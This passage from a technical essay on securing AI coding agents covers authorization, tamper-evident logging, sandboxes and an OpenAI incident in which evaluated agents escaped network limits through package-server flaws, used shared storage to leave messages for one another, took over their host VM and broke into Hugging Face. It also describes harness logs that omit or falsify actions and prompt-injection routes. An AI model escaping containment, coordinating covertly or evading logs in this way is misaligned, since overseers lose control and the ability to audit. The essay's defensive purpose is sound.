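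New specifications already build on the draft. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts it for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement of the agent's identity, which the agent presents to obtain a token. The service decides once to trust the platform's signing keys, which saves effort but makes those keys an attractive target for attackers.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

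The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard many agents use to connect to outside tools, takes a similar approach. According to Auth0 (2025), an identity company, the June 2025 revision classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which are services that accept tokens. It also required clients to state which server each token is for. Without that rule, a malicious tool could receive a broadly valid token from an agent and use it to access the repository.

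The revision of 28 July 2026 builds on this. The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to publish OAuth metadata, which lets a client discover where to get a token. According to Sage IT, a technology consultancy, servers must also check that a token was issued for them, and clients must verify which authorization server sent a response and use PKCE, a method that stops a thief from redeeming a stolen authorization code. With PKCE, the client creates a random secret and at first sends only a value computed from it. It must then reveal the secret to redeem the code.

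OAuth is old, but the way MCP uses it keeps changing. Earlier versions of MCP relied on dynamic client registration, in which a client registers with each authorization server and receives an identifier. The current version deprecates this and recommends that each client publish a description of itself at a URL, which serves as its identifier. A team that tested its integration in 2025 can't assume the test results still apply.

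The rules have also left out many tools on the developer's own machine. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, authorization was optional, and servers that communicate with the agent through a local text stream were not supposed to follow the OAuth specification. Such servers often take their credentials from environment variables or settings files. For a coding agent with several local tools, the sandbox and file permissions then have to provide some of the access control that OAuth provides for remote tools.

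### Post-quantum key exchange

Sometimes the component with the best record is no longer adequate. Two computers opening a TLS connection first run a key exchange to agree on a secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. Most key exchanges have used elliptic-curve methods such as X25519. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break these methods on a large enough quantum computer. No such machine is known to exist, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it if one is built, so source code or credentials that must stay secret for many years already need protection against this attack.

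A new cryptographic standard can be developed in public. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) recounts how the US standards agency NIST asked for public proposals for post-quantum cryptography and in December 2017 posted 69 submissions from 260 people. Cryptographers then spent years attacking them. In 2024, NIST published ML-KEM, its first standard for post-quantum key exchange.

Public review takes time to work. SIKE, one of the candidates, had reached the fourth round of NIST's evaluation when two researchers broke it in 2022, using about an hour on a single processor core. Builders therefore often combine a new method with an old one in a hybrid key exchange. The two computers run both methods, obtain the secrets s₁ and s₂, and compute the session key as

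K = F(s₁, s₂, t)

where t is a record of the messages exchanged and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who lacks either secret. If a quantum computer reveals s₁, the attacker still lacks s₂. If somebody finds a mathematical flaw in the new method, s₁ still protects the connection against ordinary computers. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019 in combination with X25519, so the break in 2022 didn't by itself expose those connections.

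A hybrid adds some complexity. An ML-KEM public key of the common middle size takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, and the library needs code for both methods. It already has the code for the old method, so it only has to add the new method and a short step that combines the two. An agent's builder should take that step from an established library too, because a mistake in F could lose the protection of both methods. The combination protects only against failures of the key-exchange methods. An attacker exploiting a flaw like Heartbleed could still read K directly from the server's memory.

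## Reusing tamper-evident logs

The libraries that encrypt an agent's connections also contain hash functions, which can protect the log of the agent's actions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, 32 bytes long for SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so anyone who has saved a log's hash can later check whether the log has changed. Existing components are therefore easy to reuse for integrity, but they meet the log's four other requirements less well.

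| Requirement | Meaning | Existing components |
|---|---|---|
| Capture outside the agent's reach | The agent can't alter the record or switch it off | Proxies, operating-system auditing and service logs, if the builder puts them in the right places |
| Order | A reader can tell which action came first | Sequence numbers within one log, and shared request identifiers to match several logs |
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | None that is enough by itself, so the builder has to compare two records |
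| Integrity | Nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed | Hash chains and Merkle trees |
| Readability | An investigator can understand the entries years later | Conventions for naming fields, which are still changing |

### From a plain file to a hash chain

The simplest log is a file that lets programs add lines but not change old ones. If the agent runs without administrator rights, it can't edit its own history. But an attacker who gains administrator rights can lift the restriction, change a line and restore the restriction, and the file will look normal.

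A hash chain makes such changes detectable, because the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, i, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i and H is the hash function. Changing the second entry changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents' tool calls from a separate machine, adds a hash-chained row for every decision. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first gap or mismatch.

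But H is public, so an attacker who controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Detecting this requires comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash saved elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ*, operators can save that hash in storage that forbids changes, or in a public log. If they save it once an hour, an attacker has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

An older technique, which *NovaFabric* (2026) credits to Schneier and Kelsey, protects entries written before a break-in. The logging program authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to produce the next one, and then erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't use it to work out earlier ones. A checker who holds the first key can recompute all the others. The technique can't protect entries recorded after the intruder takes over the machine.

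Hash chains also make it inconvenient to prove to an outsider that an entry belongs to the log. In a chain of 1,048,576 entries, the operator has to hand over every later entry, about half a million on average, including many that the outsider may have no right to see.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes how an untrusted logger can prove to auditors that a given entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. The logger uses a form of Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on up to a single root. In the paper's tests, this design handled more than 1,750 new entries a second, far more than one coding agent produces.

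Certificate Transparency uses almost the same tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Domain owners can monitor these logs for wrongly issued certificates. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates, and engineers have adapted its design to encryption keys and to packages for the Go programming language. This makes the Merkle tree a proven component by ordinary standards.

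Suppose a coding agent's log has four entries: the agent read a file, ran a test, installed a package and proposed a change. To compute the hash tree by hand, we can replace SHA-256 with a toy function that maps two numbers x and y to the last two digits of 3x + 5y. Let the hashes of the four entries be 12, 45, 30 and 72.

- First pair: 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 = 261, which gives 61.
- Second pair: 3 × 30 + 5 × 72 = 450, which gives 50.
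- Root: 3 × 61 + 5 × 50 = 433, which gives 33.

An auditor needs to keep only the root, 33. To prove that the log contains the package installation, the operator supplies that entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hash, 72, and the hash of the other pair, 61. The auditor hashes the entry to get 30, combines 30 with 72 to get 50, and combines 61 with 50 to get 33, which matches the root. If the operator had changed the package's name and the entry's hash had become 31, the auditor would have got 53 and then 48 instead of 33.

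A consistency proof works in a similar way. An auditor saved the root, 61, when the log had only two entries. The operator now supplies 50, and the auditor checks that 61 and 50 combine to 33. The first two entries are therefore still at the start of the log, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone could find false entries that fit the toy function, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a log of that size needs

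20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Doubling the size of a log adds only one 32-byte hash to its longest inclusion proof. The formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) limits a consistency proof to one hash more than that, or 672 bytes for a log of about a million (2^20) entries.

The same specification also shows why a builder should reuse a tested implementation. It puts a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could take a log of four entries, join the hashes of the first two into one string and the hashes of the last two into another, and present the two strings as a log of two entries with the same root. A programmer who forgot the bytes would notice nothing wrong in ordinary use.

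### An operator with two logs

An operator can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two trees. Suppose the coding agent uploaded a customer's data. The operator shows the security team a tree that includes the upload, and shows the customer's auditor a tree with a harmless entry in its place. Each tree grows consistently and yields valid proofs, so the two groups can discover the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can do this. They leave remedies out of their specification and tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

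One remedy is a witness, an outside party that receives each new root and signs it only if it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. With three witnesses, auditors can require two signatures on every root. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so an operator can't get signatures on two conflicting roots unless at least one witness is dishonest. The witnesses handle only hashes, so they don't need to see the records of the agent's work.

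Users still have to trust the operator if no outside party is involved, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out about logs that a company runs for itself. A timestamping service isn't enough, because the operator can get timestamps for two different roots for the same log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes its roots on a blockchain, so everyone can look up the same value. For one company's coding agents, it may be simpler to send each day's root to the customer and the auditor.

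### What an intact log can leave out

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether a valid hash chain makes an agent's record reliable. The harness, the program that calls tools for the model, usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made aider omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider hashed the false record as it wrote it.

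Records can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records omitted tool calls the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

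A stronger seal on the log can't reveal an action that the agent's software left out, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The proof compares two possible histories that are identical except that one includes a forbidden action, which the software didn't log. An auditor who has only the log sees the same entries, signatures and hashes in both cases, so any check that confirms the agent obeyed the rules in one history will wrongly confirm it in the other. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as something its system doesn't aim to provide.

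A second log that the harness doesn't write helps reveal omissions and false records in the harness's own log. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between harness and model, every process started, and every file changed, then compared this record with the harness's log. The harness had omitted any item that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or altered any item that appeared only in its own. The comparison exposed all 28 false records from aider.

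In a further 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The only problems it reported in the unaltered records were SWE-agent's real omissions. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. A team that logs a new harness should expect similar tuning.

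An outside log can also contain false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. The operating-system log recorded the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. In all 11 runs where a test had actually failed, this log showed the failure.

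### Where to record a coding agent's actions

A coding agent's records should come from places its actions can't avoid. There are three of these on the machine where it runs:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model can record every request and reply, including the files the model read.
2. The operating system outside the sandbox can record processes, exit codes and file changes. This has to cover the whole agent process, since Claude Code's per-command sandbox doesn't contain everything the agent runs.
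3. The program that adds credentials and forwards network requests can record each request's destination, its contents and whether it was allowed.

The contents matter because a harmful request can go to an approved destination. In the Claude Cowork attack, a log of domain names would have shown only an approved connection. Zhao finds a similar gap in the IETF's draft on agent identity, which requires audit records to name the requested action but doesn't require the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

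The repository service's own log is another check, since nobody on the developer's machine can edit it. Logs for hosted tools must also come from the services behind them, because the local proxy records only what the agent asked the tool to do. The harness's log is still useful for working out what the agent was trying to do, but it shouldn't be the only evidence that an action did or didn't happen.

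All these recorders should send entries directly to another machine, using accounts that can add entries but not change them. The proxy should write one entry before it forwards a request and another when the result arrives, so that a crash leaves a visible gap. If it can't write the first entry, it should refuse the request. Otherwise an agent could fill the disk and then act without a record. The drawback is that a logging failure stops the agent, but for a coding agent this usually causes only a delay.

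This arrangement needs little new code. Dai and colleagues built theirs from standard parts with about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format. They gave each of the 84 runs a network whose only route out was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. Their log took up 2.78 times as much space as the harnesses' own records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and were run under one honest operator, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

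### Log4Shell

A logging component can also let attackers in. Log4j is a free Java logging library that developers have built into thousands of other packages. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a contributor proposed a feature in July 2013 that would let Log4j fetch data from a directory server while writing a message, and the library's volunteer maintainers accepted it.

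Log4j also ran lookup commands that it found in the text it was logging. Anyone who could get text into a log could therefore make the program contact a server of their choice and run code from it. Getting text into a log is often easy, since programs log things like failed logins and search terms.

A security engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later called Log4Shell, in November 2021. It received the maximum severity score of 10. Five days after it became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, about 16 years of work for one person. Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted, but the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

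Most Log4j users only needed to log messages and had no use for remote lookups. The maintainers eventually agreed and turned off message lookups by default in version 2.15. In version 2.16 they removed those lookups and disabled the underlying directory feature by default, as The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reported.

Log4j was "proven" in the usual sense, with eight years of heavy use after it added the directory lookups that made it vulnerable. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. A private logger probably wouldn't have included directory lookups, so its users would have avoided this flaw, but they would have had no outsiders to find their own mistakes. For a function as simple as adding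 entries to a file, I expect a small logger that uses a standard hash library to be safer. A builder who prefers an established logger should switch off every feature the agent doesn't need.

This matters more for agents because much of what they log is text from strangers, such as web pages, package descriptions and tool results. The logger has to store all of it as plain data. In a simple text log, an attacker can use a line break to make part of a message look like a separate entry. *aiAuthZ* prevents this by encoding each entry in a fixed structured format before hashing it. A model that later reads the log to monitor the agent can still follow instructions planted in the text.

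### Secrets in the log

A log that captures everything an agent does also captures secrets. If the agent runs a command that prints its environment variables, any credentials among them end up in the log. The news site DevClass noted that programs use Log4j to record anything from chat messages to users' credentials. Secrets are harder to remove from a tamper-evident log, because deleting an entry breaks the chain.

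*aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by encrypting the content and storing it outside the chain. The chain covers the decision and a hash of the content. After a set period, a program erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, and adds an entry to record the erasure. Anyone can still verify the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose individual entries.

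A plain hash can still reveal content that is easy to guess. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and a laptop can hash them all and find the match in about a second. The logger can prevent this by hashing the content together with a long random value and erasing that value along with the content.

Keeping secrets out of the log is safer still. The program that adds credentials can record a token's identifier instead of the token, and the logger can replace known credentials with a placeholder. Neither measure will catch a customer's password in a test file, so the log needs access restrictions at least as strict as those on the files the agent can read.

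### Standards for agent logs

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, is developing common field names for generative AI. They cover model calls, agent steps and tool calls, and a 2026 account by the database company Greptime lists additions for MCP in version 1.39. The names are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the model provider field, so searches for the old name miss newer records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development", and according to the software company TrueFoundry, the separate repository that now holds them had no official release by 21 August 2026. Builders can use the names now if they store the version number with each entry. The conventions make logs easier to read and compare, but they don't ensure that logs are complete or unaltered.

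For integrity, the closest standard is the IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which describes services that register signed statements in a verifiable log. The IETF published the architecture as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. The programming interface was awaiting publication that autumn, and the IETF was due to discuss a format for receipts, which prove that a service registered a statement, on 17 December. SCITT is for statements about supply-chain items, such as software packages, so it suits the packages a coding agent installs, but using it for the agent's own actions would mean extending it. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a separate IETF draft for hash-chained agent logs and criticises it for having no evaluation and no way to disclose single entries.

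Few agents in use have any of these protections. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that their own software wrote, and the other 13 kept no such log. *aiAuthZ*, *NovaFabric*, *Agent Flight Recorder* and the Merkle log of agent actions in *Right to History* are research proposals.

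Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question about an agent. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

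## Isolating agents with existing sandboxes

Besides logging an agent's actions, builders can limit them by running the agent in a sandbox. Several kinds of sandbox have been in use for years, and they differ mainly in how much code a builder has to trust to keep the agent inside.

### What a builder has to trust

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them could let a program do something it shouldn't. A sandbox either restricts which calls a program can make or has something other than the host machine's kernel handle them.

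Operating-system restrictions are the lightest option. On Linux, builders mostly use three:

- Namespaces give a program its own view of the machine. The program can't find files outside that view, and with an empty network namespace it has no network to connect to. The tool bubblewrap sets namespaces up.
- Seccomp filters system calls, so that the kernel refuses a blocked call before running the code behind it.
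- Landlock lets a program give up its own access to files. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) describes it as lighter than namespaces but less comprehensive.

Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS by checking file and network access against a profile. These restrictions barely slow a program down. But sandboxed code still makes its calls to the host's kernel, so the builder has to trust all the kernel code that code can reach. Kurmus and colleagues counted 2.4 million lines of reachable kernel code on a standard Linux web server, though a seccomp filter would reduce that number.

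A container combines the same Linux restrictions with a copy of the files a program needs. Docker, the best-known container system, blocks a few dozen system calls by default and passes the rest to the host's kernel. A builder who moves from bubblewrap to Docker must therefore still trust that kernel, and usually also Docker's background service, which runs with administrator rights.

Google's open-source gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host kernel. According to tianpan.co (2026), this kernel, a Go program called Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls and handles them itself. A strict seccomp filter restricts which system calls Sentry can make to the host, so an attacker has to break out of Sentry and then get past the filter. Sentry has to be large to imitate Linux, but Go prevents most memory errors. Programs that mainly calculate run at almost full speed,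 while those that mainly read and write data run 10–30% slower.

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and can get out only through a flaw in Firecracker, which imitates a few hardware devices, or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker had roughly 50,000 lines of code when its developers described it in 2020.

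| Sandbox | What the code inside can reach | What the builder trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The host kernel's system calls, except blocked ones | The host kernel | Some tools fail |
| Container | The host kernel's system calls, except blocked ones | The host kernel and the container software | More set-up |
| gVisor | Sentry's version of the system calls | Sentry and the host calls it may make | Slower file and network access |
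| Firecracker | A separate kernel and a few imitated devices | About 50,000 lines, KVM and the host beneath them | A second kernel to start and maintain |

Start-up time is rarely a reason to avoid a virtual machine; compatibility and upkeep matter more. *Agent Runtime Isolation* gives rough start-up times of 10–50 milliseconds for Docker, 100 for gVisor and 125 for Firecracker. Even a coding agent that started a new Firecracker virtual machine for each of 500 commands a day would wait about a minute a day in total.

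Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" in its advice on deploying agents, but only when they are set up correctly. Strong isolation can also hide the agent from the owner's other defences. When companies tested Claude Cowork, their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only event logs to collect afterwards, not live monitoring.

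### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Cowork uses the virtual-machine software that comes with macOS or Windows. Claude Code has the lightest protection, because it needs the developer's own files and tools.

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. When it's on, commands can connect only to a filtering proxy. Linux enforces this with a network namespace, and macOS with Seatbelt. Commands can still read almost the whole disk, including credential files, unless the user forbids it.

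Several other defaults favour convenience:

- If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless a setting tells it to stop.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but an earlier rule that allows the command also approves the second attempt.
- The seccomp filter is optional. Under WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows, a sandboxed command can start Windows programs on the host if the filter is missing.

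Administrators can change the first two settings for a whole company, but stricter settings make incompatible tools a bigger problem. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither do most database drivers, because they ignore the proxy. A user can exempt such a tool, which then runs with the user's full access. If the exempt tool takes instructions from a file in the project folder, the agent can edit that file and so choose what runs outside the sandbox, even if Bubblewrap works perfectly.

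One newer feature keeps credentials away from commands without breaking the tools that need them. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real password or token, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. This follows the rule in the IETF's identity draft that the model should never have access to credentials. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the value, and the decryption setting is still experimental.

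For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine, or its sandbox runtime, which is a separate package built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. The boundary then also covers file tools and add-ons. In Anthropic's cloud, each session runs in a virtual machine, and a proxy outside that machine holds the user's GitHub token.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses many of the same components, but its sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, commands can normally change files only in the workspace, and Codex asks before going beyond that limit. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* adds that on Linux, seccomp filters system calls and users can switch to an older version of the sandbox based on Landlock.

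Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, shows how much depends on the way a sandbox is integrated. Since version 24.04, it has stopped ordinary programs from creating the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, because they expose more of the kernel to attack. Anthropic tells users to exempt only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's page offers a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Both instructions get the same proven component running, but OpenAI's also removes protection against attacks through programs unrelated to Codex.

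OpenAI says that macOS and Linux have utilities that isolate commands well but that Windows currently doesn't. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore built its own. The sandbox is made from old parts, and *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* lists restricted tokens, which remove rights from a program, and access-control lists, which state who may use a file. Only their combination is new, so it has little track record. Anthropic didn't build an equivalent, and Claude Code runs commands on native Windows without a sandbox. Anthropic advises Windows users to work inside WSL2. That avoids new security code, but users who ignore the advice have no sandbox, and OpenAI's is very probably safer for them.

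### The UK AI Security Institute's tools

Evaluators have a harder problem than product developers, because they may deliberately test whether a model can attack computers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, matches the sandbox to the danger of the test. Its toolkit for Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, has three main options:

- Docker Compose runs a few linked containers, which is enough for simple tests.
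- Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, handles larger environments and starts or stops containers as needed.
- Proxmox runs virtual machines for high-risk tests.

A written protocol helps evaluators choose between sandboxes. By February 2026, UK AISI's list of extensions also included virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The institute's own code mainly connects Inspect to systems that other people built and maintain. Even so, UK AISI warns that it designed the Kubernetes extension for its own infrastructure and that other organisations may have to adapt it.

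In August 2025, the institute also said it was researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. Agents broke out of OpenAI's evaluation environment almost a year later.

### Protections missing from personal agents

Some popular agents lack even standard protections. OpenClaw runs continuously on its user's machine, with access to files, email and credentials, and has inspired several similar "Claw-like" agents. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) compares the parts of these agents with those of an ordinary computer system and lists the protections they lack.

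| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an ordinary computer | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace for skills (add-ons) | Package repository | Code signing, review, sandboxing |
| The model's context | A program's private memory | Separation of text from different sources |
| Long-term memory files | File storage | Access control, integrity checks |
| Installed skills | Applications | A sandbox and limited permissions for each |
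| Email and chat connections | Channels between programs | Authentication of each channel |
| Plugins | Extensions loaded into a running program | Code signing, reduced privileges |
| Log files | Audit system | Removal of secrets, access control, integrity checks |
| Documents the agent reads | Data, as opposed to commands | Separation of data from instructions |

The researchers note that some platforms have parts of these protections elsewhere. Existing components can provide most of the missing protections. A developer could sign skills, run each one in its own sandbox and restrict who can change the memory files. The exceptions are the protections that would have to work inside the model's context, where trusted and untrusted text are mixed.

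Niu and colleagues then tested three platforms with five models on 406 attack tasks. They planted marked credentials in a copy of each platform and checked whether the marks leaked through any of nine output channels. Overall, 20% to 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination of platform and model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without special protection, whatever the model. A plugin runs inside the agent's process with all its privileges, so a well-behaved model can't stop it.

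The SeClaw platform is a version of OpenClaw with added defences. With GPT-5.4, it reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 22%. Part of the gain came from removing features, such as the ability of skills to bring plugins with them, which is some evidence for premise 4, that less code and fewer interfaces mean fewer flaws. But the effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on every platform and gained almost nothing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in two of the four attack categories. The tasks also target gaps the researchers had already identified, so the percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

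### A package server as part of the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got past their network limits through previously unknown flaws in a shared, general-purpose package server. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI explained the design in a technical report in August. Each agent worked in a container, and separate controls limited its network access. Some tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, an established JFrog product that stores packages and fetches new ones. The agents could then install software without contacting public registries themselves. Many companies use a package server this way, which reduces direct contact with the internet.

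But the server had an outside connection that the agents lacked. A flaw in any function the agents could call might let them use that connection, so every such function had become part of the boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) normally leaves an agent's tools out of the trusted computing base but includes any part of a tool that a protection depends on. It also says every interface the model can reach must withstand deliberate attack, as a kernel must withstand a hostile program. By this standard, OpenAI's package server belonged to the trusted computing base even though its main job was to deliver software.

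The server's good record came from a different setting. A company's package server mostly handles requests from its own developers and build machines, which rarely attack it. At OpenAI the clients were capable models running with some safeguards off so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. Anyone who asked whether the server faced the same adversary in both settings would have seen that its old record was weak evidence.

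Shared storage was a problem even without a software flaw. Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same credential, which let them write to the server as well as read from it. Containers did little to isolate the agents, which left messages and files for one another on the server.

A stronger sandbox alone wouldn't have closed this route, which bypassed OpenAI's network controls through the package server. Those controls still blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet after it had taken control of the virtual machine around its container.

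OpenAI had a chance to redesign the server after an earlier compromise in the same evaluation. On 5 and 6 July it took the affected copy offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents again reached the internet through Artifactory, using a separate, previously unknown flaw. In the earlier calculation of size and density, a large service had ten unknown flaws, so repairing one would leave nine.

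### OpenAI's rebuild

On 20 July OpenAI began blocking its research containers from accessing Artifactory, and it later removed the server from their environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outgoing network access.

The longer-term design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. Its main parts are:

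- **Virtual machines.** High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **Two layers of network isolation.** One set of controls works at the sandbox and another, independent set works at the cluster, the group of machines that hosts it.
- **Fewer indirect routes.** High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even through another service, except for a cached internet service that some workflows need.
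- **Fixed boundaries.** Technical controls are meant to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network rules.
- **Restricted supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach.

OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools to stop an evaluation quickly. It plans to use its own models to attack the environment regularly, because a few unrelated changes can make a secure configuration insecure. The report's general lesson is that each security goal needs several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, since no single control is fully reliable.

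Restricting supporting services addresses the cause of the July breach most directly, and the two network layers limit the damage if another service has a flaw. The virtual machines would have made it harder for an agent to take over its host, but they wouldn't have stopped it from misusing a server it was allowed to contact.

The cached internet service needs the same scrutiny as the package server, because in May agents with access to it were able to create content on an outside site. If high-risk agents only need to read pages, the service should refuse every request that could change something elsewhere. It should also refuse addresses that an agent composes itself, because even a request to read a page can carry data out in the address. OpenAI allows live fetching for other research workloads case by case, and each exception again expands what agents can reach.

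OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises outside developers to use much the same arrangement: virtual machines, separate environments for work that must not share data, and outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. An approved address is not necessarily harmless, as the Claude Cowork attack had already shown.

### Package access for a coding agent

A developer's coding agent needs packages too, but it rarely needs a package server. It needs to read certain files. A safer design separates fetching packages from using them:

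1. An import program on another machine downloads packages from the public registry. The agent has no connection to this machine.
2. The program checks each package against its published signature or hash, scans it, and waits a few days before accepting a new release, since people often discover malicious releases quickly.
3. It copies the approved packages to a disk image and records the image's hash.
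4. The agent's virtual machine attaches the image as a read-only disk, and the package manager installs from it as from any local folder.
5. If a package is missing, the agent names it in its report. A developer decides whether to add it to the next image.

| | General-purpose server | Read-only store |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Call any function its account permits | Read approved files |
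| Storage shared between agents | Writable, if the account allows it | None that they can write to |
| Credentials | Usually an account or token | None |
| Route to the internet | Through the server, if it fetches packages | None |
| New packages | Available at once | Available after approval |
| Code added to the boundary | Every function within reach | Almost none, if the virtual machine already uses disks |

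The builder can still use proven components with a read-only store. The import machine can run an established package server with all its search and scanning features, because the agent can't reach them and sees only the resulting files. Reuse and small design conflict much less when the large component is outside the agent's reach. A web server that only delivers files could also send them over the network, but the builder would then have to trust that server too.

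For a team with a stable set of projects, the image requires little storage or developer time. If the team uses 3,000 package versions averaging 1 megabyte each, the image takes up 3 gigabytes. If its agents do 40 tasks a day and 5% need something new, a developer has two requests a day to consider. A research laboratory that gives agents thousands of unrelated tasks would have far more requests and longer delays, which is a good reason to prefer a general-purpose server. It could still prepare a separate image for each task in advance, since evaluators usually know which packages a test requires.

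A malicious package can still pass the scan and enter the store, and many packages run code during installation, so installation has to happen inside the sandbox. The import program is also a target because it connects to the internet and reads untrusted files. It should run in its own virtual machine, with no access to the team's credentials. Someone has to rebuild the image when a package needs a security fix, or the agent will keep installing the old version.

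### Two readings of the incident

One reading is that existing methods can't contain the most capable agents. The server was an established product, and agents found several unreported flaws in it. Within days of a repair, they found another route. They also took over the machine running their containers, which was supposed to be a separate obstacle. OpenAI writes that such agents find flaws and configuration mistakes at machine speed, and that a single mistake in an otherwise perfect configuration may be enough. If so, some experiments may need to wait for better containment.

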